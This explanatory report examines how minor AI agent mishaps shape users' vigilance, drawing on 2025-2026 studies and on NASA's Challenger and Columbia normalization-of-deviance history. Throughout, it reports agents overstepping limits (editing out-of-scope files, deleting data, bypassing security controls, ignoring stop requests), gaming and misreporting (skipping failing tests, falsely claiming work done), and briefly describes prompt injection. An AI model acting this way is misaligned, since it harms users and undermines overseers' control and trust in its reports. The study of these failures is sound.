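# How minor AI agent mishaps affect users' vigilance and their acceptance of risk

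## What is a minor agent mishap, and what could a user learn from one?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. A mishap happens when an agent acts against or beyond what its user wanted. Some mishaps destroy data or spend money that nobody can recover. Minor ones do little harm, or harm the user can repair in a few minutes.

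In one such mishap, a programmer keeps several projects in one repository, a store of code with a record of every change. The programmer points a coding agent at the payments service's folder and tells it to touch nothing else. The agent updates a couple of files there and runs the tests, then moves up a level and edits a configuration file in a different project. The programmer sees this in the command log, interrupts, and repeats the instruction. A few minutes later the agent leaves the folder again and changes another unrelated file. The programmer reverts the stray edits. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, had a language model write this scenario from users' complaints on the forum site Reddit, so it is a composite rather than a single recorded event. With the stray edits gone, the programmer can easily continue, and gives the agent its next task.

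### How agents act and how users supervise them

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) adds that the agent plans for itself how to reach the user's goal, which excludes software that only completes a line of code as the programmer types.

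In an AI agent, a language model reads the request and chooses a tool, and the software around the model carries out the call. Such calls include reading an email, transferring funds and deleting a file (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The model then reads the result and chooses again, repeating the cycle until the agent finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. This whole stretch of work is called a turn.

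The agent chooses much of what it does within a turn, because the request leaves it open. A user who writes "fix this bug" has not said which files the agent may or may not change. Even an explicit limit is only text for the model to interpret. The instruction to stay in the payments folder did not block access to the other folders. Yan recounts a more serious case in which a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

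Users can supervise such a system through permission prompts, in which the agent asks them to approve or refuse its next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this for every action by default, but users can switch on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking about each step. Yan describes a middle option, in which the user writes rules in advance. These might let the agent send messages freely, require it to ask before spending money and forbid it to delete anything. Another middle option, used in other systems, is to have a model review each action in the user's place.

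Interrupting means watching the agent work and stopping or redirecting it, while reviewing means inspecting the result afterwards. Reviewing code usually involves reading a diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed, though a user in a hurry may read only the agent's own summary. Dhanorkar and colleagues also count work that users do beforehand, such as configuring the agent and agreeing on a plan with it.

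Each of these can fail. A prompt can stop an action before it happens, but only if the user reads it. Interrupting requires someone to be watching. Review can cover everything the agent did, but it comes too late for an action that can't be undone. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked students to have an agent draft and send an email to a professor, and a student who found a mistake in a later review could not unsend the email. In the payments case the programmer caught the first stray edit by looking at the log, and could undo it because the repository keeps old versions.

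### Overreach, plain failure and near misses

Editing a neighbouring project is an example of overreach, which is an agent action outside the scope or authority that the user meant to give. An agent can overreach while fully completing its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. An agent that deletes the rubbish and the credentials has tidied the folder, but it has also destroyed a file that the user didn't mean to let it delete.

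Their formal definition has two conditions. Let *A* be the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action *a* is overeager if

*a* ∉ *A*, and either *W*(*a*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*a*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅,

where *W*(*a*) is whatever the action changes, *R*(*a*) is whatever it reads, and *S* is a list, fixed beforehand, of sensitive places such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. An agent that merely considers an out-of-scope step has not overreached, and neither has one that glances at an ordinary file.

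*A* is the difficult part, because implicit authority exists mainly in the user's head. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the logs of coding sessions. A user asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, and the user replied that the whole presentation should be landscape. Another user might have asked the same question and welcomed the change. Tang and colleagues therefore record a problem only where the user objects or corrects the agent in the conversation. This rule is sensible for reading logs, but it leaves out overreach that the user missed or silently tolerated.

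In all these examples the agent was still trying to do what the user asked. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use "overeagerness" only for surprising and sometimes reckless steps towards the user's goal. They distinguish it from scheming and sabotage, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. A false report also counts as a mishap, even if the agent exceeds no limit. In another of the scenarios from Mittal and colleagues, an agent reports that it has created one document and corrected three others, when the new document is empty and the three old ones have not changed.

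A plain failure to do the task does not count as a mishap. If an agent tries to fix a bug and cannot, the user learns that it lacks a skill. Mittal and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent was simply not good enough, along with outages and slow service, but they count misconduct even when the task succeeds. Some cases involve both, since an agent may break something through incompetence while working somewhere it should not be. The distinction still affects what a user can learn. Poor work is a reason to check the product more closely, while overreach is a reason to check where the agent went and what it accessed or changed, which even a perfect product would not reveal. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for the dissatisfaction that can follow when an agent does something the user would not have authorised, as distinct from making an error.

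Tang and colleagues grade the consequences of an episode from no damage, through lost effort and trust, to damage that is easy to reverse and damage that is hard to reverse. Here, every grade except the last counts as minor. A mishap is forgiven if its harm was small or repaired and the user kept using the agent afterward. "Forgiven" describes only what the user did next, so a person whose employer requires them to use the agent may forgive many mishaps, however they feel about them.

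A near miss is an event that could well have ended in serious harm but by chance did not. Some forgiven mishaps are near misses and others are not. In one scenario used by Mittal and colleagues, a programmer asks for small changes and expects to review them first. The agent instead publishes them straight to the shared copy of the code and overwrites a branch that the programmer had been keeping clean. The damage was only an annoyance because it was a hobby project, but the same act on a live commercial service could have been serious. The payments case is harder to classify. Version history would have restored the files whenever the programmer found the problem, which is an example of a safeguard working as intended, but it was more a matter of luck that the programmer was looking at the log at the right moment.

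### What a user might conclude

The programmer in the payments case could draw at least five lessons. One is to check more everywhere, reading every prompt and diff in every project, on the assumption that an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore any of them. A narrower lesson is to check more only where the mishap occurred, by looking each time at which folders the agent has touched. The programmer might also change nothing, having always assumed that agents stray now and then. Or the programmer might check less, because recovery took a moment and the next stray edit hardly seems worth preventing. Finally, the programmer might stop using the agent.

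None of these is obviously foolish, because the mishap supports opposite conclusions. The agent strays more readily than the programmer had thought, but straying did little harm this time. Which fact should count for more depends on whether the next stray action will be as easy to undo, and the mishap gives little evidence about that. A configuration file can be restored with one command, but a payment or a message to a client may be impossible to take back.

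A user can also learn several lessons from one mishap. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues threw away everything an agent had changed and redid the fix by hand. The participant still expected to delegate again, but from then on spelled out the limits of each task and read the diff before accepting it. Another user might respond to the same mishap by turning off permission prompts and inspecting the finished work more closely. This user would have moved their checking to a later stage, so someone who counted only the prompts would wrongly conclude that they had grown careless.

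The fifth lesson makes the other four harder to study, because people who give up on an agent disappear from the records of its use. Those who remain may have been more tolerant from the start, so users as a group can come to look more relaxed about mishaps even if no individual has become more relaxed.

### Three measures of vigilance

Vigilance means the checking a user does and how well it catches errors, as distinct from how careful the user feels. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) separate these by splitting oversight into three parts. They gave programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted error. Perceived oversight was how thorough and confident the programmers rated themselves, from one to five. Behavioural oversight was whether they read the code, went back to the requirements, ran extra tests or questioned the agent. Effective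 oversight was whether they found the planted error and fixed it.

In one of the tasks, the number of checks a programmer runs matters less than whether any of them could reveal the planted error. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, and the error made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its own work, and feel thorough without finding the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

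The same holds for overreach. After the payments mishap, the programmer might say they now watch the agent carefully, and might open every diff, yet read only the payments code and miss a changed file elsewhere. Surveys capture how carefully users say they watch, and usage records capture part of what they do, such as opening diffs. Measuring whether they catch problems usually requires an experiment, because a researcher must know what there was to find.

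Even a real fall in checking could reflect either habituation or calibration. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. A user who has approved fifty harmless prompts may approve the fifty-first without taking in what it says. Calibration is the match between how much a user checks and how large the risk is. A user who has learned that the agent renames files reliably, and that a mistaken name is trivial to restore, may sensibly stop reading prompts about renaming. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise hold that good oversight consists in recognising when a closer look is needed, since constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of delegating.

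These two users look the same until the risk rises. If the next prompt asks for permission to delete a customer database, the calibrated user stops to read it and the habituated one approves it like the rest. Falling approval times on low-risk work therefore cannot show whether a user is becoming calibrated or habituated. Users can also miscalibrate by checking too much, as when someone spends an hour a day inspecting changes that would take a minute to reverse.

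Two related ideas describe other routes to the same behaviour. Automation complacency is the poor monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked, so it can develop without any mishap. Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept departures from its own standards. For agents, this would mean a change in *A*, the set of actions that users regard as authorised. A team that has tidied up after enough stray edits may come to expect them, and could then stop objecting even if its members still notice every one.

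Small, forgiven mishaps may teach people caution, or they may accustom people to agents that exceed their instructions. Four bodies of evidence are relevant to which of these happens. Sociologists have studied how organisations tolerated warning signs before a disaster. Experimenters have tested how people respond to near misses and to automation failures they witness. Consumer researchers have examined what customers do after software fails. Surveys, usage records and experiments from 2025 and 2026 deal with users of AI agents. Only this last group concerns systems with an agent's freedom to choose its own actions, and it covers about two years.

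## Which mishaps do agent users report, and which do they notice?

Users can learn from a mishap only if they know it happened. The payments scenario came from a much larger collection of users' own reports. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect.

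The researchers drafted a list of failure types from 120 posts, then had a language model search thousands more for types they had missed. The final list had 23 types. An automated classifier applied it to every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, fewer than 3% of the total. Two researchers checked the classifier by labelling 95 posts by hand. About 95% of its labels were correct, but it had found only about two thirds of the failures. The collection is therefore better evidence of what kinds of mishap exist than of how many there are.

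### What people complain about

The 23 types fall into seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Example from users' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | Stuck in a loop, an agent apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself |
| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% | A user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
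| Misreporting actions, files, tools or sources | 17.3% | An agent connected to Gmail told its user that it could not send email |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | An agent that was supposed to advise began rewriting the document |
| Poor social judgement | 6.8% | An agent agreed with every piece of feedback |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | An agent gave out customers' names and reservation times |
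| Passing a check without doing the work | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, an agent marked them to be skipped |

The most common type of mishap, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. This wastes time and money, but the agent doesn't necessarily do anything the user had prohibited.

Overreach appears mainly in the fourth group. In 7.5% of the failures, the agent did work outside the task, as in the payments case. In 4.2%, it took a consequential step without asking, such as publishing code before the user had reviewed it. Less often, agents bypassed a security control (1.3%), acted outside an assigned role (0.8%) or handed work to other agents without permission (0.6%). Together, these kinds of overreach make up about 14% of the failures. The group also includes the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps asking for confirmation after the user has told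 it to go ahead (1.2%).

That figure is probably too low, because the second group also contains overreach. In one of its scenarios, a user names two errors in two files and forbids any other change, but the agent rewrites large parts of the project. Mittal and colleagues class this as breaking an explicit instruction, which accounts for 13.0% of failures. In another, the agent proposes a plan that deletes nothing for now, then wipes the live database. They class this as departing from the expected course of the work, which accounts for 11.5% of failures. Neither type consists only of overreach, though, since an agent can also disobey by doing too little, such as by skipping tests the user asked for.

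False reports of work done account for 10.3% of failures. One user later discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of fifteen files, although it had reported that it had. The new function existed, but nothing in the program called it. A mishap like this can weaken the user's vigilance more than it harms the code, because a user who relies on the agent's summary misses the mistake and also gains apparent evidence that the agent did well.

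### How the complaints changed over eighteen months

Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% of the reported failures to 20.7% over the period. The share involving endless running, waste and early stopping rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month on average. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by assigning larger tasks, which gave agents more opportunity to waste resources.

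Tang and colleagues found a somewhat different trend in coding logs. Across 20,574 sessions, they counted 16,118 episodes in which a user pushed back. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports of progress made up growing shares of them, while the share in which agents expanded a task on their own initiative shrank. Over the whole period, 38.3% of episodes involved broken constraints, 22.6% involved false reports, and 10.2% involved agents expanding a task on their own initiative. An episode could fall into more than one category.

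The two trends don't necessarily conflict. Each is a share of a changing total, so disobedience could make up a smaller share of complaints on Reddit simply because complaints about waste grew. The categories also differ. In the logs, a broken constraint can be as minor as an agent asking for confirmation after its user told it not to. Neither study shows agents overreaching more often per task. Judging by the logs, agents seem to have improved faster at writing correct code than at keeping to limits and reporting accurately on their work.

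### What users remember and what they notice

Reddit posts cover only the mishaps that people find worth writing about. To get closer to ordinary experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. They first asked participants to describe a time when something had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind in question, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. Each participant was then shown five types, with a scenario for each, and said whether they had experienced them. Between 14 and 17 people judged each type, and at least one of them had experienced it.

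How often people named a type of mishap unprompted was unrelated to how many later recognised it (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = −0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, but nobody had brought it up. The ranking of complaints on Reddit was also unrelated to how many people recognised each type (ρ = 0.03). These estimates are rough because there were so few people per type, and people who have to pick one story will naturally pick a striking one. Still, researchers who ask users to recall their mishaps should not treat the answers as a record of what happened to them.

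Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each type was and how easy it was to notice, or would be if it happened to them. They tended to rate more serious types as harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, at 4.24. Participants thought this was hard to notice, along with acting without asking, handing work to other agents without permission, and falsely reporting work as done. Needless requests for confirmation, which users see as soon as they occur, averaged only 1.93 for severity.

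The correlation is about what users expect to notice. Nobody tested whether they would notice it. In 178 of the 365 ratings, the participant had never experienced the failure and was imagining it. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as easier to notice and less serious, so part of the correlation may exist because less familiar types of failure got more imagined ratings.

The figures for experience are also limited because participants could report only the failures they had noticed. Five of 17 reported that an agent had bypassed a security control, while 15 reported that one had given in to their opinion despite contrary evidence. Bypassing controls may be rarer, or users may miss it more often. Across all the failure types, more participants tended to report experiencing those they found easier to notice (ρ = 0.46), which fits either explanation.

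### When agents damage files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, as groundwork for a file system that can undo an agent's changes. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report software faults. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed incidents, 49 as demonstrations of a possible attack, and 83 as descriptions of a weakness not shown to have caused harm. The figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and attacks, and each percentage leaves out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

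Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of these cases, found out later in 10%, and never noticed in 8%. The agent seldom alerted them. In 68% of cases it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, in 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Users probably discovered most of the damage from the state of their files.

In 40% of cases the user could not recover everything, and in more than half of those they recovered nothing. Another 29% took substantial effort to fix, such as restoring from backups. The remaining 31% were easy to reverse, and only these clearly count as minor mishaps. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a repository's history cannot undo it.

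Mittal and colleagues asked survey participants about the agent's conduct, and participants expected serious failures to be hard to see. Zhong and colleagues instead recorded when users saw the resulting harm, and found that users noticed it immediately in 83% of cases. Both can be true, because an agent can take an unauthorised step that nobody sees until a folder is missing. The 83% also excludes harms that nobody discovered, since these couldn't be reported. In 8% of cases users stayed unaware, and these are known only because security researchers reported them. They typically involved agents silently leaking passwords or keys.

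### What collections of incidents leave out

People are more likely to report a mishap if it was severe. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 reports that users of coding tools had filed on GitHub, confirmed 547 safety failures, and rated 326 of them (about 60%) as high or critical in severity. In the session logs of Tang and colleagues, 90.5% of episodes only wasted the user's effort or reduced their trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes out of 16,118, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. That count is approximate, because the language model that graded the logs matched expert judgement on severity only 64% of the time. The two studies also used different severity scales, but most of the gap between them probably comes from the many small annoyances that logs capture and users don't report.

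Collections of complaints also don't show how common mishaps are, since nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that went wrong. Logs can be used to calculate a rate, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a mishap. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes per 100 user messages in agents built into a code editor and about 5 per 100 in agents that users run from a command line. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of almost 18,000 sessions, found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Its count includes every objection, while a single episode in Tang and colleagues' study may contain several.

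A low rate of objections is also ambiguous. Command-line users, who tend to hand over larger pieces of work, may object less often because less goes wrong or because they watch less closely. Both sets of logs come from people who let others see their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe their users as early adopters. The sets also overlap, since more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used came from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

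Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about agents for research, writing and administration, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. The mix of complaints varied even among the communities they used, and people who run small models on their own computers complained most about agents running endlessly. Programmers can also inspect and undo an agent's work more easily than someone whose agent sends emails or buys things.

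*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) covers more kinds of use, with 695 publicly documented incidents involving systems from chatbots to shopping agents. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. The researchers caution that these counts don't show how often such failures happen. Failures that organisations catch internally, or that nobody notices, rarely enter the public record.

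### Why the mishaps users see are mostly mild

To count the mishaps users miss, researchers have to check what the agent did even when nobody complained. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set agents standard programming tasks, compared the files before and after, and had a language model review the record of each run. On the tasks that involved writing code, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, missed the objective in 1% of runs and made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 9.8%. Most of the runs with these changes must therefore have met the objective, which gives a user little reason to look further. Newer models may behave differently, and an extra package often does no harm.

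Other hidden mishaps are expensive. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Until then the task had looked like a success, so the developer had no reason to examine the agent's other choices more closely.

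There is good evidence, at least for programming, that the mishaps users notice tend to be mild, since nine in ten of the episodes they objected to led only to wasted effort or lost trust. The evidence that unnoticed mishaps are worse is weaker, because it rests on users' expectations and on individual cases such as the cloud bill. Either way, users who judge agents by their own experience have a skewed sample, which includes many annoyances but few of the losses that go unnoticed.

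Visible mishaps may also stay mild partly because users check the agent's work. Tang and colleagues could see that the problem had been solved in 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed it after the user objected, and in only 3.0% it corrected itself unprompted. The study's reliance on users' objections favours this result. But if many mishaps stayed small because users were watching, a history of small mishaps is a poor reason to watch less.

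## How do organisations come to accept warning signs as normal?

An organisation can examine a fault for years and still come to accept it. The best-known case sociologists have studied is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had been finding damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets since 1981, and each time NASA concluded that the shuttle could fly again. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this process the normalization of deviance.

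### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's boosters in segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. At each field joint, where two segments met, a primary rubber O-ring kept hot gas from escaping and a secondary one served as a backup. The joint at the nozzle had a similar pair. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

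In a 1977 pressure test, before any shuttle had flown, the metal parts of a field joint bent away from each other, which loosened their grip on the O-rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol doubted that the bending would cause significant problems. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but which had a backup. Further tests showed that the bending could stop the secondary O-ring from sealing, so in December 1982 NASA stopped counting it as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Several managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

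Meanwhile, engineers were inspecting the boosters that NASA recovered from the sea after each launch. Four of their discoveries mark the main steps.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary O-ring in a field joint | The safety review for the next flight did not consider it |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Primary O-rings eroded in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
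| STS 51-C, January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, soot had passed the primary O-rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary one | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a formal bar on launches, then waived it flight by flight |

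The response to STS 41-B changed the standard from no O-ring erosion to an amount the shuttle could tolerate. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that one with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of only about 5%.

The loss of 0.171 inches on STS 51-B was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, that this discredited the analysis of the nozzle joint and cast doubt on the similar analysis of the field joints. Mulloy replied that engineers had found a specific cause. Technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air before each flight, and at the pressure used on that nozzle, the putty in the joint could hide a faulty seal. They had already been testing the field joints at twice that pressure.

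This explanation was plausible, but both organisations knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings in concentrated jets. Engineers had found field-joint damage on only one of the first nine flights, but they found it on more than half of the flights after NASA raised the test pressure.

NASA came to accept more serious O-ring problems, although no recovered field joint ever had deeper erosion than the 0.053 inches found in 1981. It first accepted that erosion would recur, then that gas might get past a primary O-ring, and then, on the nozzle, that a primary O-ring had failed completely while the backup held. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned a vice-president that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew. A briefing at NASA headquarters in August described the history in detail and called for faster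 work on a remedy, but concluded that flying was safe in the meantime.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold. They argued their case by telephone with colleagues at Marshall and the launch site, but had little data on how cold affected the seals. Thiokol's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. The joints were at 31°F the next day, and one in the right booster failed.

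The flight records showed that damage was more common at low temperatures, but managers saw no pattern because they compared only the damaged flights. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it counted three incidents in 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

### Did the engineers break the rules?

In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that the engineering analysis and the safe return of later flights had convinced both managers and engineers that the shuttle was safe to fly. She rejects the view that managers knew the danger and gambled.

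Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of signal that made this belief seem reasonable to people inside the organisation. Signals were mixed when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. They were weak when the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, as with the record cold before STS 51-C. They became routine when damage was so frequent that the joint seemed to be behaving as predicted.

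Engineers presented their findings to a series of flight readiness reviews, each more senior than the last. Senior officials depended on analysis from the levels below, which got shorter as it moved up. After STS 51-C, an 18-page briefing that mentioned low temperature was cut to a single page that left it out. Vaughan calls this effect structural secrecy because it results from how an organisation passes information along, not from anyone's wish to conceal it.

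The Commission judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission also found procedural lapses. Marshall never entered the 1981 erosion in its problem-tracking system. Officials handled the 1983 waiver outside the board that formally controlled the shuttle's requirements, although representatives of that board signed it. More senior levels of NASA should have learned of the formal bar on launches, but apparently did not. The Commission found no mention of the bar, or of Mulloy's waivers of it, in the briefing documents for any flight readiness review. Five days before the launch, staff recorded the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

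These lapses count against any claim that everyone followed every rule. But from 1984 engineers did report the most serious O-ring damage at the flight readiness reviews, and senior officials approved further flights knowing about it. That part of Vaughan's account is well supported, and it makes the case more worrying. Reviewers who judge new damage by whether it falls within past experience will approve more and more damage as experience accumulates, even if everyone involved is conscientious.

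### Columbia's foam strikes

NASA reorganised after Challenger and flew 87 missions without another major accident. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and, according to the investigators' summary published by Spaceflight Now, breached the heat shield on the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people.

The space shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) suggests that foam may have come loose on every flight. NASA had always expected to replace some of the shuttle's fragile heat-resistant tiles between missions and had budgeted for it, so managers treated foam damage to the tiles as a maintenance cost. They came to call the strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced this label after the Challenger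 accident to draw more attention to unfamiliar problems, but it also reduced the attention given to familiar ones.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier losses from the same part of the tank, and set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. When engineers saw the strike on Columbia and asked for photographs of the wing, managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need". As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the photographs.

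Columbia is only partly independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume published by NASA, she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents. The facts about foam hold regardless of who wrote the chapter. Vaughan also points out that Thiokol's engineers left a trail of worried memos, while the Board found no such trail about foam. By the time of Columbia, the hazard had become so familiar that hardly anyone was arguing about it.

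### What the process needs

NASA halted flights to repair a cracked fuel duct and faulty wiring, because those faults plainly threatened the shuttle. It accepted O-ring erosion and foam strikes, which were ambiguous because the shuttle seemed able to survive them. Organisations seem to accept a warning sign as normal only when people can reasonably interpret it in more than one way.

Accepting warning signs as normal also requires a standard that can change. NASA's engineers compared new damage with the damage on earlier flights, rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. The Board likens this body of experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit larger deviations. Because many people shared the standard, changes to it remained after the people who made them had left. Vaughan notes that newcomers who object to a practice may go along with it once they learn that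 this is how things are done.

Production pressure made each small step towards accepting the warning signs easier, and nobody had to order engineers to ignore a danger. NASA had launch dates to meet and a budget to defend in Congress, so it spent its time and money on problems already classed as serious. As a result, problems classed as minor did not get the tests that might have shown they were serious.

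Finally, a long time must pass without grave harm. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and each of the 24 safe returns before it had seemed to support the decision to fly. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) give this condition the most weight. In their account, repeated success changes how likely decision-makers think they are to succeed again. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system based on experience. This "fine-tuning" makes success less likely, and it continues until there is a serious failure.

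This adds to Vaughan's account. Getting used to a risk may leave the risk itself unchanged, but trimming safeguards in response to success increases it. NASA hired more safety staff after Challenger and later cut them again, and Vaughan says the run of successful missions helped make the cuts seem justified. An organisation that does this may be removing what produced its good record.

### Is this only hindsight?

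Before Challenger was destroyed, engineers saw the O-ring problems among many other anomalies, most of which never killed anyone. Those problems look like the obvious warning to anyone reading the records who knows that O-rings caused the disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, saying that it lowered its standards because it had got away with the last flight. The Board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight. A person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers did not believe that the next launch might be.

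Some of the warning signs were visible without hindsight, though. The 1977 test contradicted the design before the first flight. The erosion of 1985 exceeded a limit that the engineers themselves had calculated, and the temperature figures were already in NASA's files. Someone could have raised each of these points at the time, and in the first two cases someone did.

The objection is stronger against the theory's predictions, because sociologists chose these cases for having ended in disaster. No commission of inquiry investigates an organisation that relaxes a standard and never suffers for it, so the cases cannot show how often relaxing a standard leads to harm. Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know less about organisations that began to relax their standards and then tightened them again.

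A related worry is that the concept could be used to condemn ordinary learning. Organisations often discover that a rule was too strict and should then relax it. Whether the change is learning or deviance depends on what they have found out. If Thiokol had established why the O-rings eroded and shown that the damage would stay within limits in every condition the shuttle might meet, a new standard would have been reasonable. The Board concluded that engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam, but never why. A run of safe landings and an incomplete explanation are much weaker grounds for changing a standard.

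### The argument about AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes and discusses in a piece with the same title. Rehberger argues that language models are unreliable because they do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually become less careful or drop human oversight. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

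He is most concerned about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. A clean record is even less informative here than it was for the shuttle, because months without an attack may show only that nobody has tried yet. Unlike cold weather, an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something valuable.

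Vendors fit the theory in several respects. They have security standards, competitors and release dates, and the warnings they receive are often ambiguous. The theory is harder to apply to a vendor that tells its customers about prompt injection and releases the agent anyway. On one reading this is not normalization, because the vendor knows about the danger and has openly decided to accept it, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied believed that they were safe.

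From December 1982, NASA's official list of critical parts stated that a leak at a booster joint could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The same entry gave reasons for keeping the design, and the shuttle flew. A written warning therefore does not show that an organisation still treats something as dangerous. What an AI agent's vendor does after a new incident is better evidence. If each incident leads to tighter limits on what the agent can do, the warning is still having an effect. If the vendor only adds another sentence to the documentation and gives the agent wider access, it has come to accept more risk.

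By issuing a warning, a vendor can also pass the job of supervision to the customer. Many customers will see no attack, which is the same reassuring experience that Rehberger thinks misleads companies. The vendor is better placed to notice a pattern because it can collect reports from many customers, while each customer sees only their own agent.

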